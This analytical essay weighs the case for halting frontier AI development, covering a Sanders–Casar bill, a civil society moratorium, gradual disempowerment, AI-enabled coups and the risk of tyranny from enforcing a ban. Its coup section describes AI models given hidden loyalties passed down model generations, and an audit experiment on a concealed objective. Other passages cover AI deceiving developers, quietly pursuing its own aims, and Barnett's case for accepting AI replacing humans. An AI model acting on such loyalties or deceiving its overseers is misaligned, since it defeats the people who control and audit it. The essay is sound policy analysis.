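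The clause on exceeding human performance also covers systems that obey their owners. If takeover is set aside, the main reasons for the clause are job loss and concentrated power, since an AI that outperforms people in most domains could replace most of them. Neither justifies a permanent ban, because both problems could become manageable if governments changed who owns such systems and how people earn a living. For this part of the ban, they support only a moratorium with exit conditions like those in S. 4214.

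Casar also drew attention to a ban on "precursor characteristics", which include three abilities:

- **Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.** This stands on misuse alone, but the law needs to specify how much uplift is too much, since even a good textbook gives some. If a company can keep the model secure, limits on access might also be enough.
- **Deceiving humans.** Read literally, this would cover any model that can write a convincing lie, including many already on the market. The clause makes more sense if the worry is that a system will deceive its developers about its aims. Without that worry, fraud is the main concern, and existing law can punish the fraudster.
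- **Modifying its own functions.** Casar wants to stop AI from developing new AI in place of humans. Without takeover, the case is as limited as the case for the Sobel bill's ban on automated research.

The temporary pause fares best because it would end once a regulator was working, and that regulator could write rules against weapons misuse, poor security or secret use of a model by its owner. The sponsors' summary of the department's duties omits jobs and wealth, which take up much of S. 4214. The pause's length would depend heavily on who ran the government. A president could end it quickly with lax rules, or prolong it indefinitely by never staffing the department.

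The sponsors also argue that the bill holds companies to their own promises, a rationale that doesn't depend on any particular threat. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The argument is a good reason to doubt voluntary promises, but it doesn't show that binding rules short of a halt would fail.

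The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. President Trump had told the UN a day earlier that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. The sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if they won both chambers in the November midterms. The bill had no number on the day it was introduced, and it has not become law.

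### The civil society moratorium

The civil society statement of 29 September 2026 calls for a broader halt than either bill. It has more than 60 signatories, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They want governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI worldwide, and companies to stop deploying it. They also want investors to suspend funding and press the companies they own to comply. Because the moratorium covers deployment and sale, it would also address fraud committed with today's models. It would be much more disruptive than either bill, since every hospital or business that relies on such a model might lose it.

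The full text, as Media Rights Agenda published it, sets five conditions for lifting the moratorium:

1. **Independent certification.** Outside assessors test advanced models against international safety and human rights standards before release, and certified models have effective containment and shutdown mechanisms.
2. **Transparency.** Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents, known risks and failed tests.
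3. **Due diligence.** Companies have to identify, prevent and address harm to human rights and the environment, and they and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
4. **A ban on dangerous capabilities.** Governments prohibit systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun human efforts to contain it.
5. **Strict controls in critical sectors,** such as health and finance.

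Only the ban on dangerous capabilities depends on loss of control. A narrower ban is still justified without takeover, because a system that its operators can't control could still crash a payment network or spread malicious software. Ordinary harms justify the other four conditions and the requirement for a shutdown mechanism, which is useful for any system that malfunctions.

The signatories list lost entry-level jobs and concentrated power and wealth among the harms, but both problems could get worse even with every condition in place. S. 4214, by contrast, is specific about jobs and wealth but vague about how officials should judge safety.

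A more basic difficulty is that all five exit conditions are regulations, the narrower measures that an advocate of a halt has to show would fall short. The signatories answer that governments will never adopt them without a halt, because companies speed up again after each warning and large technology firms have fought binding rules. This is again the argument from leverage, and it rests on a claim about politics rather than about what AI can do. The claim is reasonable, but the halt is supposed to be global, and the signatories don't say who would decide that enough governments had adopted the rules for it to end.

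### Short statements with many reasons

Four other texts from 2025 and 2026 ask for less, or say less about how to get it.

| Text | Signatories or author | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | More than 800 scientists and public figures on the first day | No development of superintelligence before scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in |
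| Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | Unions, religious and family groups, consumer advocates, AI safety groups | Humans stay in charge of AI |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Employees of AI companies | Ways to verify a slowdown and bind every company at once |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026) | Dario Amodei | A coordinated slowdown, and outside evaluators inside the companies |

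The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a halt. Its preamble, quoted by the conservative group Turning Point USA, lists concerns ranging from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" to extinction. A signatory can agree with any one of these without sharing the others, which helps explain why both Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, signed it. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* links the statement to the organisers of the 2023 pause letter. One of them, Anthony Aguirre, told People Matters that the aim was "social permission for people to talk about it". Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter but not this statement.

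The texts by AI company insiders don't ask for a halt. The employees want tools, built through international coordination, that could verify a slowdown and hold all companies to the same rules, according to Fortune (2026). An advocate of any halt would need something similar to support the premise that a halt can hold. Amodei made the September call for pacing, and Musk and OpenAI head Sam Altman publicly supported him, according to AFP's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026), which the Deccan Chronicle published.

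Amodei also suggested giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check safety practices and report misbehaving AI, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. This would be useful even if sudden takeover were not a risk, because evaluators inside a company could also notice weak security, or executives using an unreleased model for their own ends. But they could do this without a slowdown, so their usefulness is not an argument for one.

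### What a broad coalition proves

A broad coalition can be evidence that support for a halt doesn't depend on one fear, and that it might outlast a change of government. Suppose a third of a statement's 900 signatories fear only takeover, a third only concentrated power and a third only job loss. If researchers proved that takeover was impossible, 600 signatories would have no reason to withdraw. Axios notes that Sanders and Bannon have also found common cause against data centers. But organisers rarely ask signatories for their reasons, so nobody knows how real signatories divide among them.

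The number of names is weak evidence that any of the reasons is true, because many signatories aren't experts and presumably rely on the same few people who are. The findings in S. 4214 can also make the evidence look stronger than it is by citing the same people more than once. They quote Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction and later cite him as a supporter of the Statement on Superintelligence. Musk appears three times, for his own warnings and as a signatory of the 2023 letter. Each quotation is accurate, but together they come from fewer people than a reader might assume.

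Coalitions also tend to ask for longer halts than most of their members can justify. When organisers join exit conditions with "and", the halt lasts until the last one is met. Suppose scientists agreed after five years that they could control superintelligence, but the public accepted it only after fifteen. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep the halt in place for the extra ten years, even though a signatory who feared only loss of control would have no reason to wait. A signatory who doesn't believe in takeover may instead have to wait for scientists to settle a question that never worried them.

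Groups that endorse the same statement often disagree about legislation. ControlAI and PauseAI both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), though they disagree about whether a country should halt before its rivals do. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also endorsed it. When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, the Alliance's head, Brendan Steinhauser, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Governments, which would have to enforce a halt, have agreed to less. In September 2026 more than 20 national leaders signed a statement started by Norway and Finland, CNA reported. They called for mandatory testing before release rather than a halt, and asked UN members to consider an institution that would convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

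## The theoretical argument from gradual disempowerment

The harm from gradual disempowerment depends on how many roles people hand over to AI, and it could happen even if each system did what its operators wanted. Mandatory testing before release, which more than 20 national leaders asked for in September 2026, would do little about it, because every model involved might pass. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known version of the argument. The paper, by six researchers, first appeared in January 2025 and was later published at a machine learning conference. It argues for a view and reports no experiments.

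### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the fact that governments, markets and cultures give people roughly what they want much of the time. One reason is that people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions can't run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Employers have to pay workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a culture depends on its members' work, since one that left them unable to feed themselves would die out.

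If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, the second reason disappears and the first weakens. Consumers can steer the economy only if they have money to spend, and voters can steer the state only if they understand what it is doing and officials carry out their decisions.

This outcome could come about without anyone wanting it. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better loses customers to one that doesn't, and a general who waits for human analysts may lose to one who doesn't wait. The losses also spread, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which opens more roles to AI. On this account, people eventually can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Because people need a great deal of land, energy and food, Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

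*Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that all this could happen even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking power.

### A state that no longer lives off wages

Suppose a country collects 100 units of tax a year, mostly from people's wages. AI then takes over most of the work, the economy grows, and the government collects 200 units, mostly from the profits of companies that own AI systems. Those companies gain leverage over the government because it now depends on them for most of its revenue.

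| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 80 | 20 |
| Tax from profits | 20 | 180 |
| Share of revenue lost if half of all wages stop | 40% | 5% |
| Share of revenue lost if companies move half their profits abroad | 10% | 45% |

The government is twice as rich and every citizen still has a vote. But a general strike has gone from a crisis to a nuisance, while a threat by companies to leave has become very serious. (Before AI, a strike would also have cut profits, so the table understates the change.)

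Government spending changes next. If training a nurse costs 10 units and she pays 15 more in tax over her career, the training pays for itself. Once AI does her job, the government gets almost nothing back, and its only reasons to train her would be kindness or fear of voters. It also has less to fear from its own staff once obedient AI systems replace the soldiers who may refuse to fire on a crowd and the tax officials who can leak documents. Meanwhile, the companies can pay for news and entertainment that present all this as progress. Voters who believe it elect a government that lowers taxes on AI, which restarts the cycle.

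Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) call a closely related idea the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some governments that live off oil or minerals to neglect their people. Rulers with oil income don't need a productive population, and rulers or companies with AI income wouldn't need one either. The resource curse isn't inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have done well from it. But Norwegians kept working and paying income tax, so their example can't show whether a democracy would survive when hardly anyone's work is worth paying for.

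The chain is weakest at the step from lost leverage to lost votes. A parliament could tax the 180 units and give everyone a comfortable income, and there would be more to share than before. Pensioners don't work either, and politicians take good care of them. (Then again, pensioners have working children who also vote.)

### Owners, voters and kings

Tom Davidson makes the objection about ownership in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. If neither people nor AIs earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. People can also have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists do now. Davidson expects extreme inequality but not the disempowerment of everyone, and he doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and the big AI companies would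 lose power. He concludes that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power.

Kulveit disagreed, replying to Davidson that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them, so people without wages depend on the state's goodwill much more than workers do. Davidson answered that property already depends on the state entirely. Kulveit seems to be right on this point, because someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, while someone who lives only on investments or benefits can't.

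Kulveit also doubts that formal ownership brings real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud made a similar comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

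One commenter on Davidson's notes objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, Parliament's side drove out James II, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to earlier ones. The history of kings so fits a violent takeover better than a gradual one. Aristocrats are a better parallel for gradual disempowerment, since most of them kept their land. But many stayed rich for generations, and what they lost went to other people.

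Ownership may matter least in culture. Kulveit cites anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have very little money but influence right-wing politics in the United States. AI systems might likewise shape what people want without owning anything. Another commenter countered that people like content that takes their side, so it might be enough to prevent this if 1 percent of AI-made content is pro-human and nearly as entertaining as the rest.

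### Advisers who would warn people

Davidson's other main objection is that leaders would see disempowerment coming. Developers who can build AI that does what people want can also build honest AI advisers that would warn a president or chief executive that current policy leads to disaster. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes further, arguing that a corrigible AI, one that works as an extension of its user, would solve the problem by making the user more capable instead of taking over from them.

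Much depends on whom a corrigible AI acts for. A sacked clerk can do more with a corrigible assistant, but so can the company that no longer needs her, which has far more computing power. Kulveit expects the AI systems in a ministry to serve the ministry itself, not the minister or the public. Officials would then approve whatever the systems propose, and a minister who objected would be in roughly the king's position.

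Warnings also have to change what people do. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested in the same discussion that leaders might accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI then takes over. The more leaders accept, the harder it gets for the rest to keep up without doing the same. Davidson adds that customers may prefer flattering AI to honest AI, and that companies may stop selling systems that criticise them. Still, he thinks the companies' employees would want honest systems and could run them internally. He is probably right that some warnings would get through, but people have acted slowly on plenty of accurate warnings about climate change.

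### Time to correct mistakes

Davidson also argues that people can wait and see because gradual disempowerment, unlike a takeover or a coup, leaves years in which researchers can study the problem and governments can fix it, with AI's help.

The usual reply is that people would be losing the means of correction themselves. In the example above, voters might notice the trend while wages still bring in half of all tax, when they could do a lot about it, but they could do much less once the share had fallen to a tenth. So the speed of the process matters less than whether the signs appear while strikes and elections still work. Some signs probably would, because job losses are hard to hide, but a slow change in who really makes decisions inside ministries is much easier to miss.

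Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument on sociological grounds. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it, as if people would not resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects more such resistance, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

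Not all of his examples help his case, since he grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the looms stayed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but only briefly, and they assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. Differences between countries are a stronger objection, because other countries could learn from one country's failure, unless holding back would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

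### How likely the process is

Davidson, a critic of the argument, tried to build its strongest version. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that don't seek power but quietly put most of their effort into aims of their own. Anyone who wants to compete has to use these systems. People come to believe that this is fine, and governments can't check each other's systems well enough to agree on limits. He concluded that this is a coherent threat model, but he still finds it hard to believe that changes this big would happen. That a critic could build such a scenario is fairly good evidence that disempowerment could happen this way, but little evidence of how likely it is.

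He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans after developers solve technical alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Duvenaud has put the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, from any cause, at 70 to 80 percent. Neither figure comes from data. No economy has ever run without human labor, so there is no record of how often a state in that position turns against its people. Jedlička uses his historical cases only as rough guides, and he also describes mechanisms without measuring them. Better evidence would have to come from the early stages of disempowerment, such as changes in the share of tax that comes from wages or in how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations, and Kulveit and colleagues propose measures along these lines.

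### What the researchers recommend

Kulveit and colleagues don't call for a halt. They suggest a progressive tax on income from AI, human oversight of important decisions, and limits on what assets AI systems may own. They also want faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They admit, however, that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

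Another co-author, David Krueger, does want a halt. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, he runs the organisation Evitable, wants enforceable international limits on AI capabilities, and has suggested ending the production of advanced AI chips. But his case in *Stop AI Now* rests largely on dangers other than gradual disempowerment. He argues that progress could be sudden, that nobody knows which abilities are dangerous, and that a system smarter than people could defeat them in ways they can't foresee.

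One of Krueger's reasons is that stopping gets harder every day because AI companies grow richer and AI becomes more deeply embedded in society. This reason doesn't depend on a sudden takeover. It supports acting early, but the right action depends on whether the harm comes from new models or from the use of existing ones.

### New models or wider use

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of the process, in which capable AI comes into widespread use and pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to live. The paper concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. That points toward rules limiting which decisions and jobs people may hand to AI.

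But the two causes depend on each other. If governments stopped the training of better models while companies kept adopting existing ones, some people would lose their jobs and some offices would hand over their routine decisions. But if the models could do only half of the work, the economy would still need people for the other half, and those people could still strike, earn money and pay taxes. A low enough ceiling on capability therefore prevents the complete disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Nobody knows how low the ceiling must be, and engineers can get a lot more out of an existing model by giving it better tools.

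In the reverse case, where models improve every year but the law strictly limits delegation to them, it would have to bind millions of employers, all with a reason to cheat. Human oversight could also become a formality, because officials who know the system is usually right, and who delay everyone by checking it, will soon stop checking. A training halt would be much easier to enforce, because at most a few dozen companies train frontier models. Ease of enforcement is the best argument from gradual disempowerment for a training halt, even though the harm comes from how people use the models.

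A parliament can forbid its own courts, police and army to delegate certain decisions to AI, and it doesn't need to inspect private companies to do so. Limits on delegation therefore look practical for the state, where the loss of human influence would probably be hardest to reverse, and much less practical for the economy as a whole.

### Whether a pause would only postpone the process

Competition drives gradual disempowerment, so if every company stopped training for two years and then started again, each would have the same reason to replace people as before. Krueger makes a similar point about an American pause, which he says "expires" after a few months or years. While it lasted, a global halt would remove the pressure to get ahead with better models, but not the pressure to use existing ones.

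A pause could still help if governments used it well, for example to pass laws that give everyone a share of AI companies or guarantee an income. These laws are easier to win now, while the economy needs citizens and they have more bargaining power. But that power falls as companies adopt AI, not as they train it. Since most businesses take years to reorganise around a new tool, they could keep adopting existing models at nearly the old speed for most of a short pause. The pause would preserve some bargaining power by keeping better models off the market, but less than its length suggests.

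It is harder to say when the halt should end. If it ended once laws protected people's income and political influence, those laws would have been tested only in a world that still needed workers, and nobody could know in advance whether they would hold in one that didn't. An advocate could ask for a permanent ceiling, but that would give up the benefits forever because of a process nobody has seen happen. It seems more sensible to raise the ceiling in stages and stop if, say, ordinary households' share of income falls too far. This is possible because the harm is gradual. The ceiling would still need to be in place beforehand, which is the part of Krueger's case that still holds.

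### Whether human control is worth a delay

Davidson suspects that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI is well aligned, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Scher) argues that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a preference for the human species.

That case resembles the case for deflecting asteroids. Extinction would destroy everything that future generations might enjoy, so even slightly reducing its probability is worth more than getting new technology a little sooner. Barnett replies that an asteroid leaves nobody behind, whereas AIs that replaced humans could build their own civilisation, and their lives might be as valuable as human ones. Someone who values the wellbeing of every conscious being equally then has no obvious reason to make large sacrifices to keep humans in charge. People alive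 now also lose out from delay, since advanced AI might cure diseases that will otherwise kill them. Barnett thinks speeding up is the more pragmatic personal choice for anyone who puts the risk of extinction from AI below about 15 percent.

Barnett accepts that AIs might not be conscious, or might suffer terribly, and that either would be a good reason for delay, but he complains that advocates rarely argue for these claims. One commenter answered that Barnett has to show that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Barnett replied that the uncertainty runs both ways. That is fair, but uncertainty favors waiting when only one of the choices is irreversible. People who delay can still hand over control later, once they know more about whether AIs are conscious, but they may not be able to regain control after losing it.

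The case against gradual disempowerment can also rest on what people living today would lose, without assuming that the human species matters as such. If a better-run neighbour annexed a country without killing anyone, its citizens would still have grounds to object, even if they became richer, because they had lost their say over their own lives. People living today would have the same grounds to object to losing their influence to AI. But a halt would also make them wait longer for new medicines, so their objection justifies a halt of a few years more easily than one that lasts beyond their lifetimes.

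## The theoretical argument from concentration of power

Tom Davidson doubts that everyone could lose power gradually, but thinks a few people could well use AI to take power from everyone else. He makes this case with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. Their argument works even if every AI system obeys its owner. It concerns systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, hacking and persuading people. No such system existed when the report came out in April 2025. Davidson and his co-authors call the risk "alarmingly high" but do not quantify it.

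### Three routes to a coup

Anyone who seizes a country by force needs a lot of help, and helpers can refuse. Soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, and even dictators have to keep their generals content. Suppose a plotter needs 500 officers, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. (Real officers watch one another, so plotters try to make success look inevitable.)

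AI that is loyal to one leader would remove this check. If robots could fight as well as soldiers, thousands of copies of one model would react to an order in much the same way, so the plotter would only have to make that model obey him. The same uniformity could protect a democracy, since every copy of a model that reliably refuses illegal orders would refuse them. Forethought expects public pressure for that kind of training but worries about haste. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a rival power rushes to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified which comes first, so in some situations the robots obey him even when his orders are illegal. A president could do something similar in the civil service by using loyal AI to replace officials who might stand up to him.

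AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create them. Once AI does most of the company's research, the executive could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, until the army bought a model that had it. This would be very hard to do today, because it takes a lot of technical work that colleagues would notice. Auditors might also catch it. In an experiment Forethought cites, researchers gave a model a concealed objective, which teams with access to the training data found and a team that could only question the model did not.

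Some plots to seize power wouldn't need any AI in the army. Executives could keep their company's strongest model to themselves and demand a version without safeguards. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each working 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee. A small group with exclusive access to that workforce could develop weapons in secret, hack into the army's machines, or find legal loopholes to weaken courts and elections. The group might need only part of the armed forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those could keep other units from intervening.

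If rivals have AI of similar strength, they can look for hidden loyalties and defend against hacking. The danger therefore depends heavily on how far one company or government gets ahead.

### Market concentration

Few companies have led the field. By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever had the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, according to Forethought. It expected the number of frontier developers to shrink. The cost of training a leading model was rising about 2.5 times a year, and by one estimate the largest training run would cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027. Once a company has paid for training, serving another customer costs little, and markets with this cost structure tend to become natural monopolies. A company with a big enough lead could protect it by buying more chips, or by persuading the government to restrict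 its rivals on security grounds.

Other trends work against concentration. Forethought notes that only four groups trained the costliest models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty did in the following years. The computation needed for a given level of performance was also falling about threefold a year, so developers with less money could often match a leading model a year or two later. Forethought finds these trends weaker than the ones toward concentration. That is hard to judge from counts made in early 2025, but the figures on both sides fit a market where many companies can afford last year's model and only a few can afford the newest.

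A lead of a few months matters more if progress speeds up. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research as in the previous three years. That is roughly the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Companies can also use a new model in their own research long before they sell it, though Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before doing research with one.

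A company could come to dominate a country without breaking any law, a route that Forethought mentions in a footnote without claiming that it is plausible. Suppose one company produces 2 percent of national output and grows by 50 percent a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent. After eleven years it would produce more than half of the total, and it could buy enough resources to become the government in practice. Such growth would be extraordinary, and the government would have years to tax the company or break it up, although citizens might meanwhile be losing their economic leverage over the government.

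### Whether this supports a halt

Concentration of power supports a training halt more strongly than most other rationales that do not depend on sudden takeover. Executives could misuse a model before anyone outside the company knew it existed, so rules on release would come too late to prevent this.

Even so, Forethought doesn't recommend a general halt. It wants companies to train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty. It also wants outside auditors to have access to training data, and several bodies, including both parties in a legislature, to know what the strongest systems can do. It says armies should buy from several suppliers and make sure that no single person commands enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Davidson and his co-authors think measures like these could make the risk very low.

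Two of their suggestions, however, are small-scale halts. They say that armies shouldn't deploy AI systems until these are far more robust than in 2025, since even one bad response might be catastrophic in a military setting. They also suggest that companies could avoid training versions without safeguards. They add that regulators could require approval before certain dangerous projects go ahead.

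| Measure | How it makes a coup harder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt | Delays the systems that a plotter would need | The government that enforces it may exempt itself |
| Wider access | Prevents one group from having far stronger AI than everyone else | Also helps criminals, so only vetted bodies can have the most dangerous abilities |
| Audits | Can uncover hidden loyalties | Auditors need training data, and tools nearly as good as the company's |
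| Antitrust | Preserves rivals that can check one another | Each rival has to pay the full cost of training |
| Limits on military use | Keep people in the chain of command | A leader may drop them in a crisis, and they don't bind a company that builds its own weapons |

Besides breaking up companies, the antitrust row covers Forethought's proposals to discourage AI developers from designing their own chips and to encourage separate firms to adapt and sell models. A halt could make these policies harder to pursue. If the leading companies agreed among themselves to slow down, as Amodei's call for coordination might require, competition authorities could reasonably ask how the agreement differs from a cartel. A law binding all of them would avoid this problem.

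Heads of state are among the people most likely to plot a seizure of power, and they would also enforce a halt. If a government stopped private companies but continued its own military project, that project would have no competitors. Forethought warns against this arrangement more than almost any other, because nobody outside the project would know enough to audit it and the whole state would depend on one supplier. This is another reason for a halt to bind the government, as the Sobel bill does.

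A halt would buy time to write rules that don't exist yet. Nobody has settled, for instance, what a military AI system should do when a president and a court disagree about whether an order is legal. Whether lawmakers and auditors need a halt to write these rules depends mostly on how fast AI improves. At today's pace they could probably write them while development continues, if they started now. If Davidson's 40 percent scenario came true, an auditor who took a year to develop a new test would always be too late. That is a good reason to halt fully automated AI research until auditors have deep access to it, but a much weaker reason to halt all large training runs.

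### Whether enforcement could create a tyranny

In 2023, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett both used the worry about concentrated power as an argument against a halt. Belrose argued that a worldwide pause was very unlikely, and that if governments achieved one, enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much.

Barnett compares an AI ban to governments' efforts to get rid of tax havens, which have failed for years because a country gains too much by becoming one. A country that defected from an AI ban might gain far more. Training also keeps getting cheaper. Barnett estimated that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level system with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million at the time. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. If an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, continued progress would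 cancel the increase within about ten years.

Better algorithms reduce the cost further, and Barnett thinks they come mostly from small experiments and published ideas. To stop this progress, governments would have to police what researchers write and what people run on ordinary computers. He concludes that maintaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. He also worries that the habits of such a state would outlast the ban, and notes that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans long after reunification.

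Supporters of a treaty can reply that inspectors would check something much narrower. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would monitor anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, and inspectors can count chips in a data center without reading anybody's messages. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests above ground also offers some encouragement, since it has lasted six decades without a world government. But a training run in a warehouse is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, which other countries can detect from far away. Belrose adds that advanced AI would be far more useful than chemical weapons, so the ban on those is a poor guide to whether states would give up AI.

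Counting chips works as long as dangerous training needs a lot of them. If the computation needed keeps falling threefold each year, that may last for years, but probably not for decades. After that, governments could either give up the ban or intrude much further into private life. One commenter told Barnett that people and states would almost certainly prefer to give it up. That seems right for most democracies, so the ban is more likely to collapse than to lead to a global tyranny. The prediction seems less reliable for governments that already want to watch their citizens and would welcome an excuse.

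Barnett's objection matters most to people who want a halt because AI could concentrate power. Someone who expects extinction can accept some risk of tyranny as the lesser evil, and Barnett agrees if an AI catastrophe is clearly imminent. He also grants that there is a decent argument for preventing AI because it could enable totalitarian rule, but says that building a totalitarian state to do so would be self-defeating.

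### Pauses that become indefinite

Barnett also thinks a temporary pause could turn into a lasting one. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of the phase-out of all its nuclear plants. Building new nuclear plants is legal in the United States, but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept tightening the rules. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society will restrict advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

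His main reason is that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe, particularly if it might hide its aims. If developers must supply that proof before a pause ends, the pause may never end. People with other interests, such as protecting their jobs, could also capture the pause.

Some moratoriums have ended fairly soon, however, including the pause on recombinant DNA research that scientists began in 1974 and the American pause on risky virus experiments in 2014. Both gave way to procedures for doing the work more safely. Halts meant to prevent concentration of power could end similarly, because their exit conditions needn't require proof about a model's inner aims. An official can check whether auditors have the training data and whether the army has more than one supplier. A law could also set an expiry date, so that legislators would have to vote to extend the pause. But Germany's three-month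 nuclear moratorium shows that a date alone is weak protection against a permanent halt once the public turns against a technology.

### Who gains from stopping

A halt can preserve the advantage of whoever is ahead when it begins. If a company has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations and a new law caps training at 10²⁵, the company keeps its model and nobody else may build one like it. A cap at the level of the best existing model would let others catch up while the leader waited. Advocates who worry about concentrated power should therefore prefer a higher ceiling than the one PauseAI proposes, or a rule requiring the leaders to share access to their models or stop using them.

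A leading company that can't train new models can still improve its results by using more computation to run a model it already has. Forethought reports that OpenAI's o1 went from about 20 percent to about 80 percent on a mathematics test this way. During a halt, the company with the most chips could use them to run more copies for longer.

Belrose worries that ending a halt could leave one or a handful of AI systems with immense power. Computer chips' performance per dollar was doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, companies could buy 16 times as much computation for the same money after a ten-year pause on training, and they might use it all at once, causing a jump in AI ability. PauseAI has since suggested limiting chip improvements as well, which would reduce the jump but make the pause still more intrusive to enforce.

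The jump would be small after a short pause. At the same rate, companies would get only about 15 percent more computation for their money after six months. A six-month national pause also wouldn't require a world government, because ordinary inspectors can visit a few known companies. Barnett doesn't claim otherwise, and says he is quite uncertain about brief pauses. Legislators could still keep extending a national pause, since Germany acted alone, and the pause would still freeze the lead at home.

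A national pause could also shift AI development abroad, as Belrose describes. Researchers who care least about safety could work for foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home, and other governments could invest more while the country that paused fell behind. If another country took the lead during the pause, the risk of a coup would move there, and that country's courts and army might be less able to prevent one.

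## Game theory of a mutual halt to avoid great-power war

A country that pauses alone may hand the lead to a rival, so governments have a reason to keep going even if they would all rather stop. Their competition could lead to war between nuclear powers, even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out when two rivals would both maintain a halt.

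### How obedient AI could cause a war

Nuclear powers deter each other because each could strike back after being attacked, usually from submarines or mobile launchers that the attacker can't find. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, review arguments that advanced AI might locate these weapons, or build a missile defence good enough to stop them. A state that expected to lose its deterrent would have to act before its rival's AI project was finished. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think it might attack data centers and chip factories with hacking, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited.

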